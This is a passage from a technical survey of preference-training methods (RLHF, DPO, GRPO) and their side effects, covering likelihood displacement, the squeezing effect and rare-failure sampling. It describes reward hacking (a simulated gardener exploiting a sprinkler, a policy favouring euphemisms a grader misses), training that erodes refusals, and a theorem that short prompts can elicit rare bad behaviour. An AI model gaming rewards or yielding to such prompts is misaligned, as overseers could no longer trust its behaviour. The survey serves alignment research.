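Another approach, from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), traces a bad response to misleading labels. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, from which its last layer computes the score. The method searches for a small set of labelled comparisons whose numbers, suitably averaged, come as close as possible to those of the bad response. It then reverses the training on those comparisons, so that the reward model partly unlearns them. Finally, it retrains the policy on the prompts that led to bad responses, with a KL penalty on the other prompts to protect the good answers.

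Liu and colleagues applied the method to policies already trained with RLHF, using 500 extra prompts to find bad responses. In a dialogue test on new prompts, judged by GPT-4, a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat its pre-RLHF version 68.0% of the time after PPO and 78.5% of the time after the repair. The reward model also favoured the repaired model, but it was the same reward model that had picked out the bad responses for repair. The improvement was smaller across all 500 prompts than on those with bad responses, which suggests that the repair made some good answers slightly worse.

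The method can only remove a harmful lesson that is in the data. Unlearning a label may help if the firecracker answer scores well because a labeller once approved of scaring off a dog, but not if it scores well because no label covers anything similar.

New comparisons can fill such gaps, and they are more useful when they target the policy's current mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written reward. They train a policy on it, collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and a safe reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the reward, then repeat the process several times.

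When a preference contradicts the reward, the correction could raise the score of the better behaviour or lower the score of the worse one. One repair method is biased towards lowering scores, on the theory that most exploitable rewards score some behaviour too highly. In one test, a simulated gardener earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and it learns to stand at a sprinkler that makes them all look wet. The correction removes the points for standing there. Without the bias towards lowering scores, the repaired reward tended to score the reference policy's mediocre actions too highly.

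The method matched or beat the alternatives in this task and three others (pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic), usually with fewer preferences. The experiments used simulated preferences and no language models. A policy that controls ten cars also has far fewer ways to misbehave than one that writes free text.

### Scoring individual tokens

Scoring each token separately could avoid penalising the sensible sentences in a partly harmful answer. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) get finer scores from ordinary comparisons between responses. They train a model to rewrite each rejected response as the preferred one, and to copy preferred responses unchanged.

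To score a new answer, the rewriting model produces its own version. Each token in the answer gets +1 until the two versions first differ. After that, a token gets −1 if the rewriting model would have chosen a different token at that point, and 0 otherwise. Ideally, an answer that starts with advice about talking to the neighbour and then turns to sedatives would get +1 for each token of the opening advice and −1 or 0 for each token from there on.

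Zhou and colleagues tried this on a dataset of safety questions, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's for safety, and a separate reward model scored their helpfulness.

| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | −2.65 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 60% | −12.23 |
| PPO, token scores added into one total | 64% | −8.22 |
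| PPO, separate token scores | 81% | −4.03 |

Ordinary PPO made the model a little safer, mainly by teaching it to refuse. Giving each token its own score made the model much safer and kept most of its helpfulness. Adding those scores into one total lost most of the benefit, so scoring tokens separately seems to matter more than the new way of training the reward model. Results were similar for a 2-billion-parameter model.

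The scores still depend on the rewriting model. Each answer is compared with only one alternative, so a good answer that takes a different approach can get many −1s. This is the second of the two mistakes, scoring a good response as bad, but here it happens word by word.

### Rules and written principles

Instead of leaving the reward model to infer labellers' reasons from comparisons, developers can write the reasons down. In a rule-based reward, a language model acts as a grader and answers specific questions about each response, and a formula turns its answers into a score. For the barking dog, the questions might be:

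- Does the answer suggest giving the dog a drug or poison? (−4 if yes)
- Does it suggest frightening or hurting the dog? (−4 if yes)
- Does it offer a lawful way to reduce the noise? (+2 if yes)

The second question catches the firecrackers, even though no labeller has seen them. OpenAI has used rewards of this kind in safety training, adding the score from the rules to the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness.

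Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* uses a list of written principles. A model drafts answers to harmful requests, criticises each draft using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness, but people still label answers for helpfulness.

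Written rules fix several of the problems with labels. A grader model can check far more responses than people could. A developer who dislikes the results can see which rule produced the bad score, reword it and grade everything again without hiring labellers for another round. Rules can also reward good responses. For example, a rule can give points to an answer that explains the danger and suggests an alternative, as would the "hostage negotiator" that Anthropic's early harmlessness data failed to produce.

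But the list of questions has to be complete. With only the first question above, the grader would not penalise the firecrackers. The grader also has to apply each question sensibly. Suggesting that the neighbour ask a vet about medication for an anxious dog is good advice, but a grader that applied the questions too literally would mark it as suggesting a drug. *Constitutional AI* also uses the model's choices to train a reward model, which again has to extrapolate to responses outside its data.

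The grader can also miss euphemisms. When it checks whether an answer involves frightening the dog, it might not flag "a sudden acoustic deterrent by the fence". If it doesn't, the policy gets a higher reward for that wording than for "firecrackers", and training will make the euphemism more common.

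## What one penalty does to every other response

Penalising a bad answer can do harm even when the reward model scores it correctly, because the probability that answer loses has to go to other responses. A short calculation shows which ones.

### Where the lost probability goes

For each option, a language model calculates a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

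$$\pi(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A real model does this one token at a time, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for a short list of complete responses, each with its own logit. To penalise response $y$, training changes the logits in the direction that reduces $\log\pi(y)$ fastest. The derivative of $\log\pi(y)$ is $1-\pi(y)$ with respect to $y$'s own logit, and $-\pi(i)$ with respect to the logit of any other response $i$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore makes these changes:

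$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,\big(1-\pi(y)\big),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,\pi(i)\quad\text{for } i\neq y$$

Penalising a response lowers its logit and raises the logit of every other response in proportion to how probable that other response already is. The logit of a response at 30% rises six times as much as that of one at 5%, whether the response is good or bad.

Suppose a badly behaved model can give only four answers to the question about the barking dog. The table shows what happens when training penalises the first answer repeatedly with $\eta=1$.

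| Answer | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a sedative in meat (penalised) | 50% | 32.4% | 14.8% | 0.9% |
| The same advice in other words | 30% | 43.3% | 59.8% | 86.0% |
| Refuse to advise | 15% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 10.9% |
| Talk to the neighbour | 5% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| **Total harmful** | **80%** | **75.7%** | **74.6%** | **86.9%** |

The first step takes 17.6 percentage points from the penalised answer. About three-quarters of them go to its paraphrase, and less than 4% go to the advice to talk to the neighbour. By the fourth step, the penalised answer has almost disappeared and the model is more harmful than it was at the start.

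This happens because training keeps penalising the same recorded answer. A developer who sampled new answers after each step would soon see the paraphrase, by then the most common answer, and penalise it too. In both cases, a single step that penalises any other token gives the largest boost to the model's most likely token. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives this rule for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt.

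A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because other logits may have risen more. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives a formula for the change in the total probability $Q_S$ of any group of responses $S$, accurate for small steps:

$$\Delta Q_S=\sum_{i\in S}\pi(i)\,\Delta z_i\;-\;Q_S\sum_j\pi(j)\,\Delta z_j$$

The first term is the direct effect on the group, and the second is the effect of keeping the total at one. Putting the penalty's logit changes into this formula for a single response $i$ gives a simple test. Its probability rises only if

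$$\pi(i)+\pi(y)>\sum_j\pi(j)^2$$

The right-hand side is large when one response dominates. If the penalised response is also rare, only the dominant response may pass.

In the barking dog table in the first section, 60% of answers recommend talking to the neighbour and 0.001% recommend firecrackers. The sum of the squared probabilities is 0.43. Only the advice to talk to the neighbour has a higher probability than that, so it is the only answer that can gain when training penalises the firecrackers. With $\eta=1$, it rises to 69.5%, while earplugs fall from 22% to 17.4% and the sedative falls from 2% to 1.3%. The developer would be happy with this result, but only because the model's most common answer was already good. If the most common answer had been the sedative, the same penalty would have made it even more common.

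### An early success with penalties

Researchers were penalising unwanted tokens before RLHF became standard for chat assistants. Language models of the time often repeated the same phrases over and over. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

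Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds the following loss for each unwanted token $c$, such as a word that would repeat an earlier phrase:

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}}=-\log\big(1-\pi(c)\big)$$

This loss lowers the token's logit by an amount proportional to $\pi(c)$, so the decrease gets smaller as the token becomes rarer. But a plain penalty on $\log\pi(c)$ lowers the logit in proportion to $1-\pi(c)$, which grows as the token becomes rarer.

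The most thorough version of the method used this loss throughout training, then fine-tuned the model on its own continuations for 1,500 updates. This cut the repeats from 44% to 5.8%. The model's perplexity on real text rose from 25.6 to 26.7, which means it predicted that text slightly less well. In 82% of comparisons, crowdworkers preferred its continuations to the original model's.

Repetition is unusually easy to penalise because a program can find every instance without human labels. Welleck and colleagues also kept training the model to predict real text, which showed it what to write instead.

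### The squeezing effect

Penalties push probability towards the model's most likely option. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that when each option has its own weights, a penalty always raises the probability of the most likely of the other options. The remaining options tend to lose probability if the distribution is already concentrated, and they lose more if the penalised option was already improbable.

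One demonstration used a simple classifier with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, the probability taken from the penalised class spread evenly among the rest. When a few classes dominated, penalising the most likely one raised the probability of the other likely classes. When the penalised class had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the most likely class gained probability and every other class lost it, including three that had been fairly likely.

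DPO often creates this last situation because it usually trains on a fixed dataset of answers that people or other models wrote, and the model being trained may assign those answers low probability. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and random words, and all of these probabilities eventually fell during training.

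To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the token to which the model gave the highest probability at each position in each preferred answer. During DPO, the total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, whereas ordinary training on demonstrations raised the log-probability of the preferred answers only from −130 to −90. The top tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

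DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, which is a partial safeguard. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that this reduction is often too small. Rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability can produce a large, noisy gradient even when the loss is small.

Ren and Sutherland's counter-intuitive remedy is to train the model to imitate both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the later penalties fall on likely text. They tested it on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one trained on the preferred answers alone. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

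### How penalties spread through shared parameters

In the four-answer example, each answer had its own logit, so penalising one affected the others only because probabilities must sum to one. A real network calculates all its logits from the same parameters, so changing those parameters to make one answer less likely also directly changes the logits of similar answers.

Ren and Sutherland write the change in the probability of an observed response $o$, after training on an example $u$, as a product of three factors:

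$$\Delta\log\pi(o)\approx-\eta\;A(o)\;K(o,u)\;G(u)$$

$G$ is the push from the training example, with opposite signs for demonstrations and penalties. $K$ measures how strongly the network's parameters link $u$ and $o$. $A$ accounts for the softmax. If $K$ is large, a penalty on $u$ also makes $o$ less likely.

This spillover can be useful or harmful. The next table repeats one penalty from the four-answer example. In the third column, shared parameters lower the paraphrase's logit as much as the penalised answer's. In the fourth, they do the same to the refusal, which might happen if the refusal reads "I can't recommend hiding a sedative in meat."

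| Answer | Separate logits | Paraphrase falls too | Refusal falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a sedative in meat (penalised) | 32.4% | 42.6% | 35.6% |
| The same advice in other words | 43.3% | 25.6% | 47.5% |
| Refuse to advise | 18.6% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Talk to the neighbour | 5.6% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| **Total harmful** | **75.7%** | **68.1%** | **83.1%** |

In the last column, a single correct penalty on a harmful answer raises the harmful share from 80% to 83.1%.

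Penalties spread to paraphrases in practice. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, paraphrases of the rejected answers lost probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred ones, although training used neither set of paraphrases. The rejected answers themselves lost probability fastest, so the effect was weaker for responses less similar to them. But the network, unlike a person, treated all the responses that ChatGPT had written as very similar to one another, however different their meanings.

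### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss allows the preferred answer to become less likely, even though each update promotes that answer as well as penalising a worse one, which should make DPO safer than a bare penalty. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

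The researchers produced this effect in about the simplest setting possible. The prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with one token to show whether it agrees. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of replies, and repeated the experiment with ten prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred reply before training and at its lowest point.

| Model | Training preferred | Preferred reply | Replies with another meaning that gained |
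|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" to "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" to "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" to "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" to "No" | 99% → 3% | none notable |

In the last row, the probability mostly went to other spellings of "Yes", so the displacement was benign. When the two replies had similar meanings, replies with the opposite meaning often became more likely.

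Razin and colleagues explain this with the geometry of the network's last layer. The network represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, whose logit is the dot product of $h$ and $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a lot in common because both words express disagreement, and the subtraction removes much of what they share.

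For example, suppose each vector had two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with $(1,0)$ for "Yes", $(-1,0)$ for "No" and $(-1.5,1)$ for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(0.5,-1)$. Moving $h$ by this amount lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, but raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but the model has become more likely to say "Yes".

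### Preference training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing could undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and an automated judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer refusals. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the better one.

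Both models became less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The only goal of the training was refusal, so the drop did not come from an attempt to make the models more helpful.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another. This is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

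To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the vectors $h$ at every position in a response, giving $H^+$ for the preferred response and $H^-$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\!\cdot H^- -\|H^+\|^2$$

A high score means that the network represents the two responses in a pair similarly. A public preference dataset was sorted by this score, and groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking were used for training. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these losses.

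When Razin and colleagues filtered the SORRY-Bench data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding a loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, another common fix, also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less. Training on a dataset of human-labelled responses from a variety of models caused no displacement.

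The filter's drawback is that it discards at least 85% of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, trains on them using a curriculum, which controls how training introduces pairs of different difficulty. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MixDPO beat two methods that protect the preferred answers by adding terms to the loss. Those tests measured general alignment, so they don't show whether MixDPO would have prevented the fall in refusals.

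### Competing explanations

Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, conflicts among many training examples, long responses, or the imitation training before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary, since displacement occurred even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, and also in models that had skipped the imitation stage.

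In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a single pair of answers made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. After one step on a whole set of pairs, however, many preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to updates for one answer affecting others with related meanings. This is compatible with the findings of Razin and colleagues, who saw the worst results with near-synonyms and over many steps.

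Similarity between the preferred and rejected answers and the low probability of the rejected answer also seem to be separate causes. In the refusal experiment, each model had generated its own responses, so the rejected ones probably did not have a low probability, and similarity explains the result better. But similarity cannot explain the squeezing in Ren and Sutherland's classifier, because the penalty was applied there without a preferred answer.

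*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the displacement to the DPO loss, which never normalises its implicit reward, the score it derives from the policy's own probabilities. The loss therefore doesn't fully account for responses outside the dataset, and the displacement concentrates on a few outlier tokens. The paper proposes an extra term that mainly corrects low-probability tokens.

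*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines how DPO penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Let $t$ be the factor by which a response's probability has changed. The KL divergence uses the function $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at $t\approx0.37$, when the response has lost nearly two-thirds of its probability. The paper proves that a method can resist displacement only if the minimum of $f$ is at $t=1$ or higher, though this condition may not be sufficient. SquaredPO, the paper's alternative to DPO, had less displacement and similar benchmark scores, but the main tests used a single model and dataset.

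These explanations can all be partly right. The loss allows the preferred answer's probability to fall, while the softmax and the network's representations determine whether it does and which responses gain. An overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) concludes that pairs of similar responses might contribute more to this fall than other pairs. It also notes that DPO tends to weaken a model's performance in mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to a maths problem are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses is likely to go to a wrong one.

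### Penalties on a model's own answers

Sampling answers from the current policy would solve the problem if its only cause were that the rejected answers are improbable. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* using GRPO, which always trains on fresh samples. They had models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters write eight answers to each maths question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they applied one update, measured how the probability of the correct answers changed, and reset the model.

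For many questions, the correct answers barely gained probability, and for some they lost it. When the researchers removed the penalties and only rewarded correct answers, many of the weak gains became several times larger. The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one case, the model had found the right solution but written it in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, so it also penalised the correct reasoning.

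A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on rewards, with no penalties, still scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. On problems like these, penalties can even work well on their own. Deng and colleagues kept the penalties but weakened them on the tokens whose representations most resembled the correct answers. This consistently improved maths test scores for models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) similarly derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before the update.

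In models that use search tools, the same problem can make GRPO training collapse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a formula for how much penalising wrong answers holds down the probability of correct ones. The effect is larger when the model assigns a wrong answer a low probability, and when the wrong answer's representation is close to that of a correct answer. Both mechanisms proposed for DPO therefore also appear in reinforcement learning.

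### Weakening penalties on improbable answers

Several recent methods reduce the penalty where it is most likely to backfire. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(s-0.1)}}$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens in the rejected answer. If $s$ is 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and the penalty is almost unchanged. At 0.1 the gate halves the penalty, and at 0.02 less than 2% of it remains. The gate also reduces the gap between the two answers as measured by the loss, so training keeps pushing up the preferred answer's probability for longer.

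The table shows results for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 5,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The figures are average changes in log-probability. A fall of 11.9 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
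| DPO after imitating both answers | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift (one global weight on rejected answers) | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO (aims for a fixed gap) | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO (aims for fixed rewards) | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO produced nearly the widest gap between preferred and rejected answers, but mostly by making everything in the table less likely. With the gate, the preferred answers became slightly more likely, and the rejected ones still became roughly 1,500 times less likely. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, training the model to imitate both answers before DPO, protected unrelated answers somewhat but didn't help the preferred ones. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as the gate without detecting improbable answers, so limiting how far the rewards can drift may be enough to provide much of the benefit.

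Mouiche and Bahi repeated the comparison with four models and two datasets. With the gate, the preferred answers gained probability in all eight cases. With ordinary DPO, the loss varied widely, and the preferred answers lost 6.2 on one model with 7 billion parameters and almost nothing on another.

*ACPO* (2026) also weakens the rejected answer's term in models that handle images and text. Under ordinary DPO, the preferred answer's implicit reward rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. With ACPO, the preferred answer's reward stayed fairly steady and the gap between the two rewards grew slightly. A reward of +2 still means the preferred answer was more likely than under the reference model, so DPO had lost part of an earlier gain in this case.

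There is less evidence that these methods improve what users see. Language model judges preferred the answers from Mouiche and Bahi's gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi did not measure the balance between safety and helpfulness.

This gate is meant to weaken penalties on improbable answers, but it usually wouldn't weaken them for rare harmful ones, such as the advice to throw firecrackers, because it depends on the probability of a typical token instead of the whole response. If a model writes a particular 100-token answer once in 100,000 attempts, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.89. That is far above the threshold, so the penalty would apply at full strength if the answer appeared in the training data.

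## Finding and reducing bad responses that are rarely sampled

On-policy sampling trains the model on responses drawn from its current policy, so the penalties apply to what the model actually writes. But training directly penalises a response only when the policy produces it. As the policy recommends sedatives less often, training penalises those recommendations less often too.

### The odds of seeing a rare failure

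Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million responses. The chance that a million training samples contain no example of it is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%$$

A harmful response with a probability of one in a million will appear about 1,000 times if the finished model writes a billion answers. Developers need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and seeing it once allows only one training update against it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

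A model with only two possible answers, one good and one bad, shows how progress slows. Give each answer its own logit and apply the average policy-gradient update again and again. Once the bad answer's probability $p$ is small, each step adds roughly the same amount to $1/p$:

$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}}\approx\frac{1}{p_t}+2\eta G$$

Here $G$ is the gap between the two rewards and $\eta$ is the step size. If $2\eta G=1$, reducing the probability of the bad response from one in 100 to one in 200 takes 100 steps, but reducing it from one in a million to one in two million takes a million steps.

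The updates are also noisy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if the reward is zero except on an event with probability $\varepsilon$, the signal-to-noise ratio of a policy gradient from one sample is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a one-in-a-million event, this bound is 0.001. Averaging $N$ samples improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so it takes about a million samples for the signal to match the noise. The paper is about rare successes, but the proof applies to any rare event, including a failure if training penalises nothing else.

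*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that a response can become rarer without ever appearing in training. For example, penalising an undesirable answer about a sedative might also make one about firecrackers less likely. The bad responses most likely to remain after training are rare ones that the network represents differently from anything that was penalised.

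### What the KL penalty leaves behind

With a KL penalty, the ideal policy still gives some bad answers a nonzero probability, so even unlimited sampling would not remove them. If one response scores 5 points below another, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{-5/\beta}$, which is about $4.5\times10^{-5}$ when $\beta=0.5$. The odds of the sedative answer against the advice to talk to the neighbour then fall from 1:30 to about 1:660,000, and more training does not lower them further.

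Zhao and colleagues point out that this forces a trade-off. The ideal policy, which has the highest return (average reward minus the KL penalty), still gives some bad answers, so any policy that gives fewer must have a lower return.

A developer could weaken the KL penalty instead. Reducing sedative answers to one in a billion would require a $\beta$ below about 0.3. But if the reward model mistakenly gave the firecracker answer a score of 6, as in the earlier example, a penalty that weak would result in that answer having a probability of about 90%.

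The KL penalty determines where training would end up, but how long it takes to get there depends on sampling. Dropping the penalty removes the lower limit it places on the probability of a bad response, but doesn't make rare failures any easier to sample.

### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

A response that is very rare after one prompt may be common after another. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out a bad behaviour however rare it was to begin with. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

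$$P=w\,P_{-}+(1-w)\,P_{+}$$

A scoring function rates any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the weight $w$ is above zero, and that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt whatsoever. It also assumes that the two components are distinguishable: text from the ill-behaved one must differ from what the other would write by at least $d$ per sentence on average, measured by KL divergence. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

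$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

Because $w$ appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/d$ sentences. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/w)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would also add only $6.9/d$ sentences.

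The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the model contains a component that stays bad after every possible prompt. A softmax gives every response some probability, but that doesn't guarantee such a component exists. The assumptions may also fail if penalties change the ill-behaved component itself instead of just reducing its weight. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component from a real model, so they used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. In their tests, Llama 2's chat model did lose its good behaviour, roughly as the theory predicted.

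They also found that their estimate of $d$ was about five times larger for a model trained with RLHF than for one trained without it. They conjecture from this that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. They recommend exploring methods that adjust a model's internal state while it writes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Training a second model to find failures

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, tackles the sampling problem by training a second language model to produce the first one's failures. It begins by defining a target distribution that favours low-scoring responses:

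$$\pi_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}$$

The number $k$ controls how strongly the target is weighted towards low scores. The formula also includes the policy's probability, so among equally bad responses the target gives more weight to those the policy is more likely to produce. The table applies the formula to the barking dog example with $k=5$, before training and at a later stage when the sedative and bait responses have almost disappeared.

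| Answer | Score | Policy at start | Target at start | Policy later | Target later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 2 | 82% | almost 0% | 85% | almost 0% |
| Refusal | 0 | 15% | almost 0% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Sedative | −3 | 2% | 67% | 0.00001% | 1% |
| Poisoned bait | −3 | 0.999% | 33% | 0.00001% | 1% |
| Firecrackers | −3 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 98% |

The target shifts to the firecracker answer once the more common failures are gone, even though the policy still gives that answer only once in 100,000 attempts.

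Like the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the target is impractical to calculate exactly, so RePULSe trains a proposal model $q$ to approximate it. The proposal can start as a copy of the policy, and is updated once for each policy update. Its training loss is the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, which is large if the proposal misses a kind of failure that the target includes. Because $q$ only approximates the target, RePULSe weights each sampled response in proportion to $\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-kr(x,y)}/q(y \mid x)$. This gives less weight to responses that the proposal produces more often than the target does.

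The policy's update has two parts:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{bad}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers, and the second lowers the probability of the failures found using the proposal. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Larger values lowered the average return, and smaller ones reduced bad answers less.

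Zhao and colleagues first tried a different second part for RePULSe, which compared the bad samples with one another. The policy quickly learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst, because those scored above the group's average. They also decided against the unlikelihood loss, since it weakens as a token becomes rarer. The plain penalty they chose can squeeze probability towards the model's most likely answer. RePULSe also rewards good answers in the same update, which should help keep that answer good.

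### How well RePULSe worked

In the simplest test, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any of a list of words, mostly swear words. The researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly because the outputs were so short. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower probability than standard reinforcement learning did, with almost the same average reward.

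This test had no KL penalty, so the standard methods stalled because they rarely sampled the bad outputs. Without that penalty, the policy also collapsed into phrases such as "member member", which the classifier scored favourably. With a strong KL penalty, the outputs were more natural, and RePULSe still produced fewer bad ones for a similar return.

The larger tests used 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some meant to provoke harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if its reward-model score fell below a threshold they had chosen after reading examples.

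| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL penalty strength $\beta$ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Threshold for a bad response | −5 | −7 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

In both settings, RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff between average return and bad-answer rate than the alternatives, particularly where bad answers were rarest. It did so with half as many policy updates, because every method had the same total number of samples and RePULSe used half of them for the proposal model. It also appeared to resist an automated attack better, though that test used only ten prompts.

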